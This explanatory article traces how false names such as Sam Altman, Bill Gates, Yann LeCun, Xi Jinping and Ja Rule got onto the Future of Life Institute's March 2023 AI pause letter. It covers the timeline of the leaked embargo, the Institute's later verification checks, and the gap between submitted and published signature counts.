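# Fake and unverified signatures on the March 2023 AI pause letter

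## The letter and how its signatures were collected

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter calling on artificial intelligence laboratories to pause the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released on 14 March 2023, for at least six months. The Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, hosted the letter on its website with a list of signers and a form that let any visitor add a signature. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak signed. The list also briefly included Sam Altman, Bill Gates, Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, none of whom had signed. Some real signers then publicly disagreed with parts of the text, and several researchers whose work the Institute had cited objected to how it used that work. How the false names got onto the list, and how much they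 should count against the real ones, depends largely on how the Institute collected signatures.

### What the letter asked for

The letter's central demand is that labs pause at once. The pause should be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors", and if nobody can arrange that quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". During the six months, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for advanced AI, which outside experts would audit, so that any system following the protocols would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also asks policymakers for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to distinguish synthetic material from real, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research.

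The proposed pause would have allowed work on existing systems to continue. The letter describes it as a step back from a race towards ever-larger models, not a halt to AI development in general. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, adds that the call concerned "a very small pool of actors" and did not cover products already on the market.

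In *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, published in Fortune, Kahn (2023) pointed out that the letter explained neither how to measure a model's "power" nor how anyone would verify a pause. The FAQ partly addressed the first point by proposing the amount of computation in a training run as a reasonable proxy for power, so that a pause could apply above some threshold. This vagueness probably made the letter easier to sign, because researchers could endorse its general direction while doubting the particular request, as a number of signers did.

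### Who wrote it

The Institute was founded in 2014. Its founders include its president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, and Jaan Tallinn, who also co-founded Skype. Musk's connection with it became an issue almost immediately. He had given it $10 million in 2015, according to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, and Hendrix (2023), in *AI researchers, executives call for pause on training new systems*, described it as an organisation that Musk funds and advises. The first Reuters report, which survives as KSL's *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'*, called the Musk Foundation its primary funder, based on an entry in the European Union's transparency register. Reuters later corrected its 31 March story, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, to call the foundation "a major" donor instead of the primary one.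 In the same story, Tegmark said that Musk had no part in drafting the letter.

According to the FAQ, the Institute's staff drafted the letter "in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell" and the heads of several non-governmental organisations that work on AI. Bengio is a Turing Award winner who helped to develop deep learning and founded Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Russell, at Berkeley, co-wrote the standard AI textbook. The Institute wrote that everybody else on the list learned of the letter only when it asked them to sign, so they had to accept the finished text or stay off the list.

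### Two streams of names

Signatures reached the list by two routes, one of which was personal invitation. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), by two MIT students who surveyed early signers, reports that the Future of Life Institute approached hundreds of leading researchers and industry figures individually and had their signatures weeks before publication. The final wording can hardly have been ready more than two weeks before publication, because the letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), mentions GPT-4, and a footnote in its PDF edition cites an ABC News report of 16 March. The Institute may have circulated an earlier draft or added the footnote late. Either way, its staff had been in touch with the people who signed by invitation, so it had its own grounds for believing that these signatures were genuine. It told Vice that it had verified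 the signers "through direct communication".

The other route was a public web form, open to anyone. In its newsletter of 31 March, the Future of Life Institute urged subscribers to read the letter, share it with friends and colleagues, and add their own names. Petitions commonly combine a few famous names, which show expertise, with many others, which show breadth of support. But without a further check, the organiser of a petition cannot tell whether a professor signed a web form or someone else entered the professor's name.

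That further step seems to have been missing in the first hours. The best evidence comes from a thread titled *FLI open letter* on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many people concerned about AI risk write. Commenters there saw LeCun's name on the list and then saw it disappear. One of them believed that the Institute had checked the most prominent names individually, and that someone running the form was deleting fake entries when they noticed them. Under this approach, names appear at once and false ones stay up until someone spots them.

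The alternative is to hold names until they have been checked. A commenter in the thread who had helped to run an earlier petition, on behalf of the blogger Scott Alexander, said that one of its two organisers read every name before it went up. They looked at new entries every hour or two and left off any they were unsure about until they had asked around or thought it over. According to another comment in the thread, checking emails from prominent signers of the AI letter might have delayed their names by six to 48 hours. Such a delay matters to a campaign trying to build momentum in its first day, but much less than the doubt that false names can cast on a list.

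These are outsiders' impressions of a live web page, but they fit the Institute's own account. In its FAQ, the Institute concedes that some people were "incorrectly and maliciously added to the list", which would have been very unlikely if someone had confirmed each entry before it appeared.

Names from both streams went onto a single list, and at first a name's position did not reliably show which stream it came from. Altman and Gates, neither of whom had signed, were at the top of the list before the letter's official release, according to Gorrell's article *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* in the technology publication Pirate Wires.

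### The embargo and the dates

The Institute had planned that release around a press embargo, under which journalists receive a text in advance and agree to publish nothing about it before a set time. This gives reporters time to read and make calls, and the organisation gets its coverage all at once. An embargo has a further use for an open letter, because the list of signatures should grow by invitation only while the text is private, so that the public first sees the letter with well-known, genuine names already on it.

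The planned press day was Wednesday 29 March. A press release of that date from Mila (2023), Bengio's institute, says he co-signed the letter "today" and invites journalists to an online question session with Tegmark, Bengio and Emilia Javorsky of the Institute at 12:30 p.m. Eastern time that day. The exact hour the embargo was due to lift is harder to establish. Stein-Perlman (2023) posted the text on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *FLI open letter*, at 04:04 on 29 March. If the forum's clock was set to Coordinated Universal Time, as seems likely, that was four minutes past midnight in New York, which is consistent with a midnight release but does not prove one.

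The embargo failed. The Institute explained two days later that the letter had been "shared on social media" too early. The form was evidently already accepting names, so people the Institute had never contacted could add entries before it was ready for them.

The letter bears an earlier date, 22 March 2023, which has caused some confusion. The Future of Life Institute has treated this as the release date. *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), its press release of 21 September, gives 22 September as six months after the letter's release. Struckman and Kupiec and several news reports also give 22 March as the day of publication.

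Coverage from the time suggests that the letter appeared the following week. Vice reported that it appeared on a Tuesday, which was 28 March. *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam* (Mathews, 2023), published in Fortune on 30 March, says "yesterday". Kahn's article went online at 6:34 a.m. Eastern time on 29 March, and Reuters published its first story the same day. In *Elon Musk and other tech leaders call for pause*, Kelly of CNN places the letter two weeks after the announcement of GPT-4, which also gives 28 March, since 22 March was only eight days after the announcement. Reuters used the safest wording, calling the letter "dated March 22".

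22 March is probably the date on the document, perhaps the day the Institute settled the text or opened it to invited signers, and the letter probably became widely public between the evening of 28 March and the morning of 29 March. The coverage suggests that people noticed false names within hours of the list becoming public, rather than after a week, as treating 22 March as the publication date would imply.

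### Why the names mattered

News organisations led with the signers. Fortune put Musk and Wozniak in its headline, and Reuters opened its report with Musk. Axios' *Key lines from Elon Musk, others' call to pause AI development* (2023) listed Musk, Wozniak and the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang ahead of "more than 1,000 others". The Institute did much the same in its newsletter, inviting readers to join Bengio, Wozniak, Yuval Noah Harari, Musk and Russell.

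The signatures mattered not only because some signers were famous but also because the letter contains little argument of its own. It states that advanced AI poses profound risks, cites a dozen works in a footnote, and then makes its demands. One commenter in the LessWrong thread complained that it never explains why future systems would be dangerous. Another thought the benefit lay in a headline saying that industry leaders agreed, whether or not any pause followed. Struckman and Kupiec similarly credit the letter's fame to the credibility that expert signatures gave it.

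If that is right, a false name did more harm to this letter than it would have done to a petition that relied on numbers or reasoning. The clearest case is Altman's apparent signature, which, as Gorrell observed, made it look as though the head of OpenAI was calling on his own company to stop training its next model. That would have been the biggest news in the letter if the signature had been genuine.

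### Four different problems

Accounts of the episode tend to conflate separate problems that call for different responses. The opening of the Vice article puts signers who backtracked, signers who turned out to be fake and researchers who disagreed with the letter into a single sentence. The Institute's FAQ also combines two of these under one question, about signers who have "hedged" and others who "claim they never signed".

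A false signature is an entry in the name of someone who did not sign, or of an invented person, and the only way to correct it is to delete it. Altman's signature was false. A spokesman for the Institute told Reuters that Altman had not signed, and Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's vice-president, told Gorrell that the entry was fake.

An unverified signature may be real, but nobody has confirmed it with the person named. Musk had signed the letter, but readers outside the Institute who had just learned that the Altman entry was fake couldn't know Musk's was real until Krystal Hu, a Reuters reporter, confirmed it. The Institute may well have known already. Whether a signature counts as verified therefore depends on who checked it and how, and most people who sign through a web form are not well known enough for a reporter to contact them.

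Some people who did sign the letter later said publicly that they disagreed with part of it. Emad Mostaque, chief executive of the AI company Stability AI, tweeted that he did not think a six-month pause was "the best idea" and did not agree with everything in the text. His signature is genuine, but his tweet casts doubt on how much agreement readers can infer from a signature.

The letter also cites researchers' work as evidence, whether or not they signed. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the first work in the letter's first footnote. She objected that the letter misused the paper, which is about the harms of existing language models and the power of the people who control them, not about AI becoming too powerful. Her objection is to the citation and doesn't depend on whether the signatures are genuine.

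## The false names that appeared in the first days

The first false entries appeared on the evening of Tuesday 28 March 2023, while the letter was still under embargo. That night and the next day, journalists and forum users recorded entries in the names of at least five people who had not signed: Sam Altman, Bill Gates, Yann LeCun, Xi Jinping and the rapper Ja Rule. Nobody seems to have kept a full record of the list as it changed. News reports, forum posts and a few timestamps establish the order of events reasonably well, but they often show only that a name had appeared or gone by a certain time.

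### Tuesday night

Altman's entry left the most evidence. A Bloomberg report republished by Carrier Management (2023) said his name was on the list on "Tuesday night", and Gorrell saw it at the top, along with Gates's. *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that the name had "briefly appeared then disappeared". TIME published that story at 04:01 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) on 29 March, one minute past midnight in New York and three minutes before Stein-Perlman's forum post. A magazine and a forum user are unlikely to have published so close together by chance, so the embargo very probably ended at midnight Eastern time, and Altman's first entry was added and removed before then.

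One commenter probably saw Altman's entry before the Institute deleted it, but later doubted having seen it. In *Culture War Roundup for the week of March 27, 2023* (2023), a thread on the discussion forum The Motte, the commenter included Altman in a list of notable signers. The file name of an image attached to the comment appears to be a timestamp, which would date it to about 11:47 p.m. on Tuesday in New York. The commenter later added the note "guess it was a hallucination" after failing to find Altman in any surviving version of the page.

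Reuters had only the Institute's statement that Altman had not signed when it published its first story, because OpenAI had not yet responded. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson for OpenAI, told Bloomberg that he had not signed.

The Gates entry is less well documented. Gorrell reported it at the top of the list before the embargo lifted, and Aguirre called it fake in the same email in which he disowned Altman's. He wrote that the Institute had removed both names as soon as it learned of them. He was replying to a question Gorrell had sent on Tuesday night, so Gates's name was probably on the list for a few hours at most.

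LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Meta, revealed that his own signature was false. "Nope. I did not sign this letter. I disagree with its premise," he tweeted, according to *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of ‘Powerful’ AI* (Yao, 2023). Twitter builds the time of posting into each tweet's ID number, and LeCun's decodes to 10:55 p.m. on Tuesday in New York, about an hour before the embargo ended. Forum users saw his name on the list and then saw it vanish, but none of them noted where on the list it stood. The commenter on The Motte described LeCun as absent from the list and committed to not signing, so the Institute had probably deleted the entry within an hour or so of his tweet. LeCun had also deleted the tweet by the time Yao's article appeared on 30 March.

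The entry for Xi Jinping is harder to date, but a forum user copied it out in the same discussion in which others passed on LeCun's denial, which suggests Tuesday night or early Wednesday. It misspelled Xi's affiliation as the "Poeple's Republic of China" and gave his position as "Chairman of the CCP", a title the Chinese Communist Party abolished in 1982. It also listed the Order of the Golden Eagle, the Order of Saint Andrew and the Grand Cordon of the Order of Leopold. Xi does hold all three, from Kazakhstan, Russia and Belgium respectively, so whoever wrote the entry had done some research. There is no sign that anyone asked the Chinese government about it. By the time Vice published its account, no earlier than Wednesday, the Institute had removed Xi's name from the list along with Altman's and LeCun's.

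### Wednesday 29 March and after

Gorrell reports that Altman's name appeared again after the embargo had lifted and the letter was spreading on Twitter, although Aguirre had already told him that the Institute had removed the name and tightened its vetting. Gorrell does not say what time the name reappeared, where it was on the list or how long it stayed there. Perhaps some readers were seeing an old copy of the page stored by their browser or the website's servers. More likely, someone entered the name again and the form accepted it, because at least one new false name also reached the list that day.

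Gorrell saw Ja Rule's name at the top of the list on Wednesday. He thought it might be a reference to a routine by the comedian Dave Chappelle, who mocked a television channel for seeking the rapper's opinion after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The evidence against this entry is weaker than that against Altman's. Gorrell quoted no denial from the rapper or the Institute, and wrote only that Ja Rule "seems to have appeared". He concluded that the signature was false because it was so unlikely, and few readers would disagree.

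While Gorrell was writing, the Future of Life Institute posted a notice that it was still collecting signatures but no longer displaying new ones. Coverage from the following days reports no new false names, as expected with the display paused. On Thursday 30 March, Yao counted nearly 1,200 published signatures, with many more on hold. On Friday 31 March, the Institute published its FAQ, in which it admitted to false entries but did not say whose names they used. Readers who had seen Altman's name on Tuesday could learn what had happened to it only from the press.

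### The names that reporters confirmed

Reporters writing about the letter on Tuesday and Wednesday therefore had to work out which of the famous names were real. Perrigo wrote that TIME could not verify every signature. The Verge's *Elon Musk and top AI researchers call for pause* advised caution about new names because people were reportedly adding some as a joke, and gave Altman as its example.

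Several prominent signatures were genuine. Krystal Hu of Reuters confirmed Elon Musk's and Emad Mostaque's, and Mostaque also told Bloomberg that he had signed. Mila confirmed Yoshua Bengio's in a press release. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns on the harms of technology, spoke to Bloomberg about the letter on behalf of its executive director, Tristan Harris, who had also signed. Gary Marcus, a New York University professor and well-known critic of the AI industry, and Simeon Campos, who runs the AI safety start-up SaferAI, told TIME why they had signed. WIRED's report, *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, quotes two more signers, Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin and Marc Rotenberg, who directs the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

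The support for Yuval Noah Harari's signature was less independent, since according to Gorrell, Tegmark vouched for him. Tegmark was in a good position to know, but readers who already distrusted the list had little reason to be reassured by its organiser. No journalist checked most of the thousand or so other names.

### Jokes and plausible entries

The Xi and Ja Rule entries look like jokes, and they probably misled very few people. A reader who notices the misspelling "Poeple's Republic" can dismiss Xi's signature without outside information, and a rapper's apparent endorsement is unlikely to change anyone's view of the letter. The entries still embarrassed the Institute because they showed how easily anyone could get a name onto its list.

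The other three were believable. LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning. Bengio had signed, so it was easy to imagine that LeCun had too. His name would have suggested that the head of AI research at one of the largest technology companies favoured a pause. Gates co-founded Microsoft, which had put $10 billion into OpenAI, according to WIRED. Readers could not tell from the entries that they were false and had to wait for someone to deny them.

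Altman's name mattered most because the letter asked for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It addressed all AI labs, but some forum users argued that in practice only OpenAI would have to stop, because they knew of nobody else training such a system. On that reading, Altman's signature made the letter close to an announcement by OpenAI rather than a demand from outsiders. The commenter on The Motte reasoned similarly, picking out the signers who could authorise the training of a more powerful model and concluding that all of them except Altman "only barely qualify".

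An error in the letter's draft made Altman's apparent signature still more misleading. The version WIRED first quoted asked for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, "including the currently-being-trained GPT-5". WIRED later updated its story to match the final text and noted the error in the earlier draft. Wong told WIRED that OpenAI was not training GPT-5. Anyone who saw Altman's name under the draft wording would naturally have thought OpenAI's chief executive was confirming that it was. It isn't clear whether the public page ever carried that wording, but journalists had seen it.

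Whoever entered Altman's name may well have meant it as a joke, as The Verge suggested, but it did harm because many readers could not recognise it as one. TIME, Bloomberg, Reuters and The Verge limited the damage by reporting his name as doubtful or false, perhaps partly because the embargo had given some reporters time to make enquiries before midnight. Forum and Twitter users worked from the live page and had no such protection. As one forum user pointed out, LeCun already knew that the Institute had listed him wrongly, so most of the damage to its reputation remained even after it deleted the entry.

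### What Altman, Gates and LeCun thought of the letter

None of the three supported the pause. OpenAI's first response was defensive. Wong told Bloomberg that the company had spent more than six months on the safety and alignment of GPT-4 (making it behave as its developers intend) after training it. This implied that OpenAI already did, for its own models, some of the work the letter wanted a pause for. At an event at MIT in April, Altman agreed that more capable models called for more caution, but said that the letter lacked most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed, and he called the draft's claim about GPT-5 silly. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) reported that he signed a short statement on the risk of extinction from AI at the end of May, so his objection was to this proposal and not to public warnings about AI in general.

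On the Monday after the letter came out, Gates told Reuters in an interview carried by ThePrint, "I don't think asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges." He found it hard to see how a pause could work globally, thought the technology would bring huge benefits, and preferred to "identify the tricky areas". Gates disagreed more mildly than LeCun, because he accepted that AI raised problems and mainly doubted that a pause would solve them.

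LeCun rejected the letter's premise from the start and soon campaigned against it. In April he and Andrew Ng, the founder of the online education company DeepLearning.AI, held a YouTube discussion called "Why the 6-Month AI Pause Is a Bad Idea", which drew thousands of viewers, according to VentureBeat. The false entry had therefore listed one of the letter's most prominent opponents as a supporter. It also gave LeCun an opportunity to reject the letter publicly before its official release.

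### How the false names got through

Two explanations for the false names circulated at the time. The British press reported that the letter launched without protocols for verifying signatures, which matched the forum users' impression that new names were not held back. The Institute's FAQ instead emphasised the leak, after which people "maliciously" added names before the Institute was ready to publish widely.

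Both explanations can be true of Tuesday night. The leak explains how strangers reached the form several hours early, but the missing hold is the only good explanation for why the list displayed whatever they typed. The Xi entry is the clearest evidence of the missing hold, because anyone who had read it before it went up would have stopped it.

The Institute's account explains Wednesday's false names less well. According to Gorrell, Altman's second entry and Ja Rule's both appeared after the embargo had lifted, when the Institute was publicly inviting signatures. So the leak cannot have been the only cause, and the FAQ, which describes names added before wide publication, does not cover these two.

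The Institute may have planned to have checks ready by midnight and run out of time, but it has not said what checks it intended. A commenter under Stein-Perlman's post suggested on Wednesday that the broken embargo had caught it unprepared. Another had noticed by 6:01 that morning, New York time, that the form now asked signers to validate an email address, which shows that the Institute could add a basic check quickly. But Aguirre described the tighter vetting as a response to the discovery of the false names, not as something already scheduled, and whatever the Institute changed on Tuesday night did not keep Altman's name from returning.

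The lack of a hold on new signatures seems to have been the main cause of the false names, and the leak seems to have made them appear sooner and at a worse time. If someone had read each name before it appeared, the leak would still have brought in false submissions, but probably none of these entries would have reached the public list. If the embargo had lasted and the form had worked the same way, pranksters would most likely have found it on Wednesday morning instead. The leak did take away the few hours in which the Institute's staff might have caught the weakness themselves, and it put the false names in front of reporters who were still preparing their first stories.

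Nobody has publicly claimed responsibility for the entries, and neither the Institute nor the reporters who covered them have named a culprit. It is unclear whether one person or several were involved. The carefully researched list of Xi's honours and the bare use of Altman's name could easily have come from different people with different motives. The Institute's word "maliciously" is therefore an inference about motive, which is less reasonable for someone who signed as Ja Rule than for someone who entered a rival's or an opponent's name to mislead.

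## How the Institute changed its checks

Anthony Aguirre first described the fix in a reply to Gorrell on the night of 28 March 2023. He wrote that the Institute had removed the Altman and Gates entries and "tightened our vetting process", but did not say how. He may have meant that the form had begun asking people to confirm an email address, which was the only change outsiders noticed.

Altman's name then came back. Deleting an entry does not stop someone from submitting the same name again, unless somebody blocks the name or reads new entries before they appear. An email check does little to help, because a prankster can confirm their own address. Hendrix also found that on Wednesday, after staff had removed Altman and Gates, the list still included "John Wick, The Continental, Massage therapist", which uses the name of Keanu Reeves's character in a series of action films.

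### The pause on new names

The more important change came on Wednesday. Until then, the Institute had published names first and removed false ones later. That day it posted the notice that Gorrell saw while he was writing, under the heading "Signatories list paused due to high demand". The Institute said it would keep collecting signatures but leave them off the page "so that our vetting processes can catch up".

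The hold covered only new names, so the 1,100 or so already on the page stayed there, although many had been added with little or no checking. Someone pasted a copy of the Future of Life Institute's paused list into a Google Groups discussion. None of the known false names is near the top of the pasted list, but Craig Peters, the chief executive of Getty Images, appears thirteenth and again about fifty places lower. Much further down, a visiting scholar's entry appears twice in identical words, and another entry is just the word "Abbas". All of these entries may come from real people, but nobody had removed the repeats, and if the Institute was running a duplicate filter, it missed even an exact match. The pasted list has no date, so it may include names that the Institute added some time after the pause began.

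The Institute added names during the pause. Yao counted nearly 1,200 on Thursday 30 March, and Reuters reported more than 1,800 by Friday, so staff were probably releasing names in batches as they cleared them. Mathews reported in Fortune on Thursday that the Institute was still vetting new signatures.

High demand, the reason given in the notice, was a real difficulty, as the number of forms would soon show. But the Institute did not mention false names there, and a visitor who read only the notice would have taken the pause for an ordinary backlog. In Pirate Wires the night before, Aguirre had linked the tighter vetting to the fake entries. In its FAQ on Friday, the Institute linked its "verification challenges" to the broken embargo instead.

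### How much the Institute vouched for

Vice reported the Institute's broadest claim, that all signatories had been "independently verified through direct communication". This cannot have been true of every name on the page, since John Wick is a fictional character and nobody could have reached "Abbas" from the public entry alone. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Vice's report, in the next paragraph, that the Institute had paused the list while it verified each signature.

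Vice may have broadened a narrower statement. The Institute's notice used nearly the same words, "independently and directly verified", but only about signatures near the top of the list, and Vice reported the claim just after naming several well-known signers. A report that GBH (2023), Boston's public broadcaster, carried on Wednesday supports this reading, because in it the Institute spoke of "confirmed signatories" and gave Bengio as an example. The likeliest explanation is that staff were talking to reporters about the well-known signers. A spokesperson could also have overstated how much the Institute had verified, and the published quotation is too short to show which happened.

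By Friday, the Future of Life Institute said in its FAQ that it had improved its process, and made the narrower claim that "all signatories that appear on top of the list are genuine". It did not describe the improvement or mention contacting signatories directly.

Guaranteeing the signatures at the top of the list made sense, because Altman, Gates and Ja Rule had all appeared there. It also gave readers their first rough way to tell verified signatures from unverified ones. But the Institute never said where the top ended. In the pasted copy, famous signers come first, then people who work on AI, then mostly professors, then everyone else. A reader could not tell whether the guarantee covered, for example, the doctoral student in Prague who is about fiftieth.

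"Independently" was unclear too. The Institute was checking its own list, so it presumably meant that its staff, rather than an outsider, had confirmed each of these people separately. This was enough for anyone who trusted the Institute. But several people working in AI had told Gorrell privately that the list was "basically impossible to vet" and that they "didn't trust any of it". A promise about the first few dozen names gave them no reason to trust the other thousand.

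### The checks the Institute now describes

The Future of Life Institute has since published a fuller account of its checks, under the heading "How does verification work?". The Institute says that every published signature goes through email verification, spam and duplicate filters, and a review by a member of a "data vetting team". It calls a signature "verified" only if staff have also been in direct contact with the person, or if the person has publicly declared that they signed and readers can view the declaration online.

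This is much more precise than anything the Institute said in March 2023. The Institute now separates the checks every name goes through from those only some do, and concedes that some listed names lack the stronger kind of confirmation. For example, an engineer who signs through the form and confirms an email address can appear on the list without being "verified" in the Institute's sense.

It is less clear which letters the account covers. The same text appears with the list of signers of the Institute's letter on AI research priorities (Future of Life Institute, 2016) and on the signatories page of its *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016). Both letters are years older than the pause letter. Both pages also make the same mistake of listing the public declaration twice, so the Institute probably wrote the text once and set its website to attach it to every list of signers. If so, the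 account also covers the pause letter, although an August 2026 copy of that letter's main page includes only a link to the full list and not the account.

The starting date is also uncertain. The earliest known copy of the wording is from June 2025, more than two years after the pause letter. The Institute may have written it earlier, perhaps even in the weeks after the false names appeared, but there is no evidence of that. The standard text also appears on a 2016 page, but that does not mean anyone reviewed those signatures in 2016. The account is good evidence of what the Institute says it does now, but weak evidence of what staff did with any particular name on the pause letter in spring 2023.

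The Future of Life Institute can also remove names after publication. Under "Signature corrections" on the letter's page, it invites anyone who believes their signature has appeared in error to write to it. This helps only people who find out that their name was used. LeCun learned of his false signature within hours because many people were watching the list and knew who he was, but a little-known engineer might never hear that a colleague had entered their name as a joke.

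### Five entries put through the checks

To see what each check can do, suppose that five forms arrive. One is the misspelt Xi Jinping entry. Three name Sam Altman, Yann LeCun and Ja Rule, with believable job titles. The fifth names a software engineer nobody has heard of. Each sender uses a throwaway email address, which the reviewer can see along with the name, job title and employer. The times in the table are rough assumptions, except the delay for direct contact, which is the six to 48 hours a forum user suggested for prominent signers in 2023.

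| Entry | Email confirmation | Spam and duplicate filters | Human review | Direct contact or public declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, "Poeple's Republic of China" | Misses it | Miss it | Catches it at a glance | Unnecessary |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Misses it | Miss it the first time | Catches it if the reviewer sees how surprising it is | Catches it with one message to OpenAI |
| Yann LeCun, Meta | Misses it | Miss it | May miss it | Catches it with one message to LeCun |
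| Ja Rule, musician | Misses it | Miss it | Probably catches it | Probably brings no answer, so the name stays off |
| Unknown engineer | Misses it if false | Miss it if false | Misses it if false | Could catch it, but staff are unlikely to try |
| Time needed | A minute for the signer | Almost none | About 30 seconds a name | Six to 48 hours of delay |

Email confirmation is the weakest check here, because it only shows that whoever filled in the form can open a particular inbox. It would stop a prankster who entered LeCun's real address, since the confirmation link would go to LeCun and alert him that someone was using his name. It is more useful when a person reviews the addresses. A free webmail address beside Altman's name would give the reviewer a reason to doubt the signature, while a confirmed OpenAI address would be fairly good evidence that it was real. Requiring a work address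 would exclude retired people and anyone who would rather not sign through an employer's account, and many of the pause letter's signers described themselves as retired.

The filters deal with repeated submissions, such as hundreds of forms sent by a program or a second form sent when a person presses the button twice. They can't distinguish a single false name from a genuine one. They could have helped when Altman's name returned if the Institute had kept a record of deleted names and compared new entries with it. A filter that compares entries only with the current list would have missed his name, because staff had already deleted the first entry. A duplicate filter may also reject a genuine signature if a false entry under the same name is already on the list.

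Reading the entries is a first step that catches most of the fake signatures in famous names. A reviewer needs no special knowledge to spot Xi and Ja Rule. Spotting Altman takes a little, because the reviewer has to notice that the head of OpenAI would be asking his own company to stop. LeCun is harder, because a reviewer who did not follow his views could easily have approved his entry. A simple rule to hold every name that a newspaper might put in a headline until the person confirms it would solve this. The reviewer would then only have to recognise that LeCun was famous, without guessing his views.

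Direct contact is the strongest check if staff find the contact details themselves. A message to the address on the form would go to the prankster, who could claim to be Altman. The Institute does not explain in its account where its staff get the details. A public declaration has a similar weakness, because someone has to confirm that the account or website belongs to the person named. For Altman or LeCun, either step takes a few minutes of work and then a wait.

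The engineer passes all the checks that the Institute applies to every published name. That is the right result if the engineer is real, but if not, the list has gained an invented supporter and nobody is likely to notice. One fake entry does almost no harm, since the signature of an engineer readers have never heard of doesn't change their minds about AI. A few thousand would matter, but only because they would inflate the total number of signatures.

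### Publishing first or holding first

The 2020 petition for the blogger Scott Alexander is an example of holding names for review. The New York Times was preparing an article about his blog, Slate Star Codex, and he did not want the newspaper to print his real name. At his request, a few supporters wrote a petition to the editors. Early signers included the investor Paul Graham and the psychologist Steven Pinker, which made the list an obvious target for pranksters. The organisers read each name before publishing it, so they added names in groups through the day and kept a number of fake ones off the list.

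Even this simple system would probably have kept false signatures in famous people's names off the pause letter. But neither it nor the Institute's present review would detect a plausible false signature in an unknown person's name.

The main argument for publishing signatures before checking them is speed. Signers like to see their names at once, and a fast-growing list encourages others to join. Thousands of readers may also spot errors faster than a small staff could, as they did with LeCun. But readers notice famous names and skip the rest. They also find an error only after it has done some damage, and the pause letter's readers included reporters looking for a story.

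Holding names takes staff time, which grows with the number of forms. At 30 seconds each, 1,100 entries take about nine hours to read, which two or three people could manage in a morning. Reading 30,000 entries would take 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work for one person. Reviewers also make mistakes, and a genuine signer whose name never appears may reasonably feel ignored by the organisers. Outsiders can't correct such an error because they never see the names staff hold back.

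The Institute could have held well-known names until someone confirmed them and published the rest once the signers had confirmed an email address. The five false names that journalists and forum users recorded in the first two days all belonged to famous people, so this partial hold would have caught every one of them and taken perhaps a few dozen messages. To catch the film character John Wick, someone would also have had to read the entries. The Institute now uses a similar method, with a light check for everyone and a stronger one for some, but someone also reviews the ordinary entries.

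### Forms received and names shown

Holding names back helps keep unverified signatures off the published list, but an announced total may still include them. An organiser who keeps collecting forms while publication is paused can report either the number of forms submitted or the number of names published after any checks. For the pause letter, these figures were far apart by the end of the first week. On Friday 31 March, when Reuters reported more than 1,800 signatures, *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* (Akhil, 2023) invited subscribers to join "over 30,000 other concerned individuals" who had signed. By those figures, about one form in seventeen had led to a published name.

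The gap explains why reports from the same few days seem to contradict each other. Vice opened its article with "more than 30,000 people", a number that can only have come from submitted forms, and then described a list that the Institute was still verifying. Neither Vice nor the newsletter told readers that most of the 30,000 were not yet on the page.

The Institute wrote in its FAQ that "over 1800 CEOs and over 1500 professors" had signed the letter. That is more than 3,300 people, well above the total published on the day the FAQ came out. The Institute called the FAQ a live document, so it may have updated the numbers later. If it did not, it was counting job titles that people had typed into the form, most of which staff had not yet checked.

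Later totals are further apart still:

| Date | Total | Source | Kind of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2023 | More than 1,100 | Kahn; Gorrell | Published |
| 31 March 2023 | More than 1,800 | Reuters | Published |
| 31 March 2023 | Over 30,000 | Akhil | Submitted |
| Spring 2023 | Over 50,000 | Struckman and Kupiec | Probably submitted |
| Later in 2023 | Nearly 35,000 | WIRED | Unclear, perhaps published |
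| 21 September 2023 | More than 30,000 | Future of Life Institute | Unclear |
| June 2025 to August 2026 | 31,810 | Future of Life Institute | Probably published |

Struckman and Kupiec wrote that the letter had gathered over 50,000 signatures in fewer than two months, but they did not say where the number came from. It is far higher than any total on the Institute's pages, so it is most likely the number of forms submitted. If it is, and if 31,810 names passed the checks, more than a third of the forms never produced a lasting signature. People who did not confirm their email address could account for many of these, along with repeats, jokes, withdrawals and names that staff never reached. Nobody has published a breakdown, and it would be wrong to treat the whole difference as fakes.

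Between Thursday and Friday of the first week, the published count rose by about 600. At that rate, the backlog of about 28,000 forms would have taken roughly seven weeks to clear, even if no more had arrived. The Institute may have sped up its checks by relying more on filters and less on reading, but it has not said so.

The Institute also changed how it described the signers. In its March newsletter it called them "concerned individuals", and in its September press release it referred to more than 30,000 "experts, researchers, industry figures and other leaders". The earlier phrase was more accurate, because the list includes many people who fit the later description but also a staff nurse, a bookseller, several retired people, a signer who gave her occupation as "Mother", and hundreds of names with no occupation.

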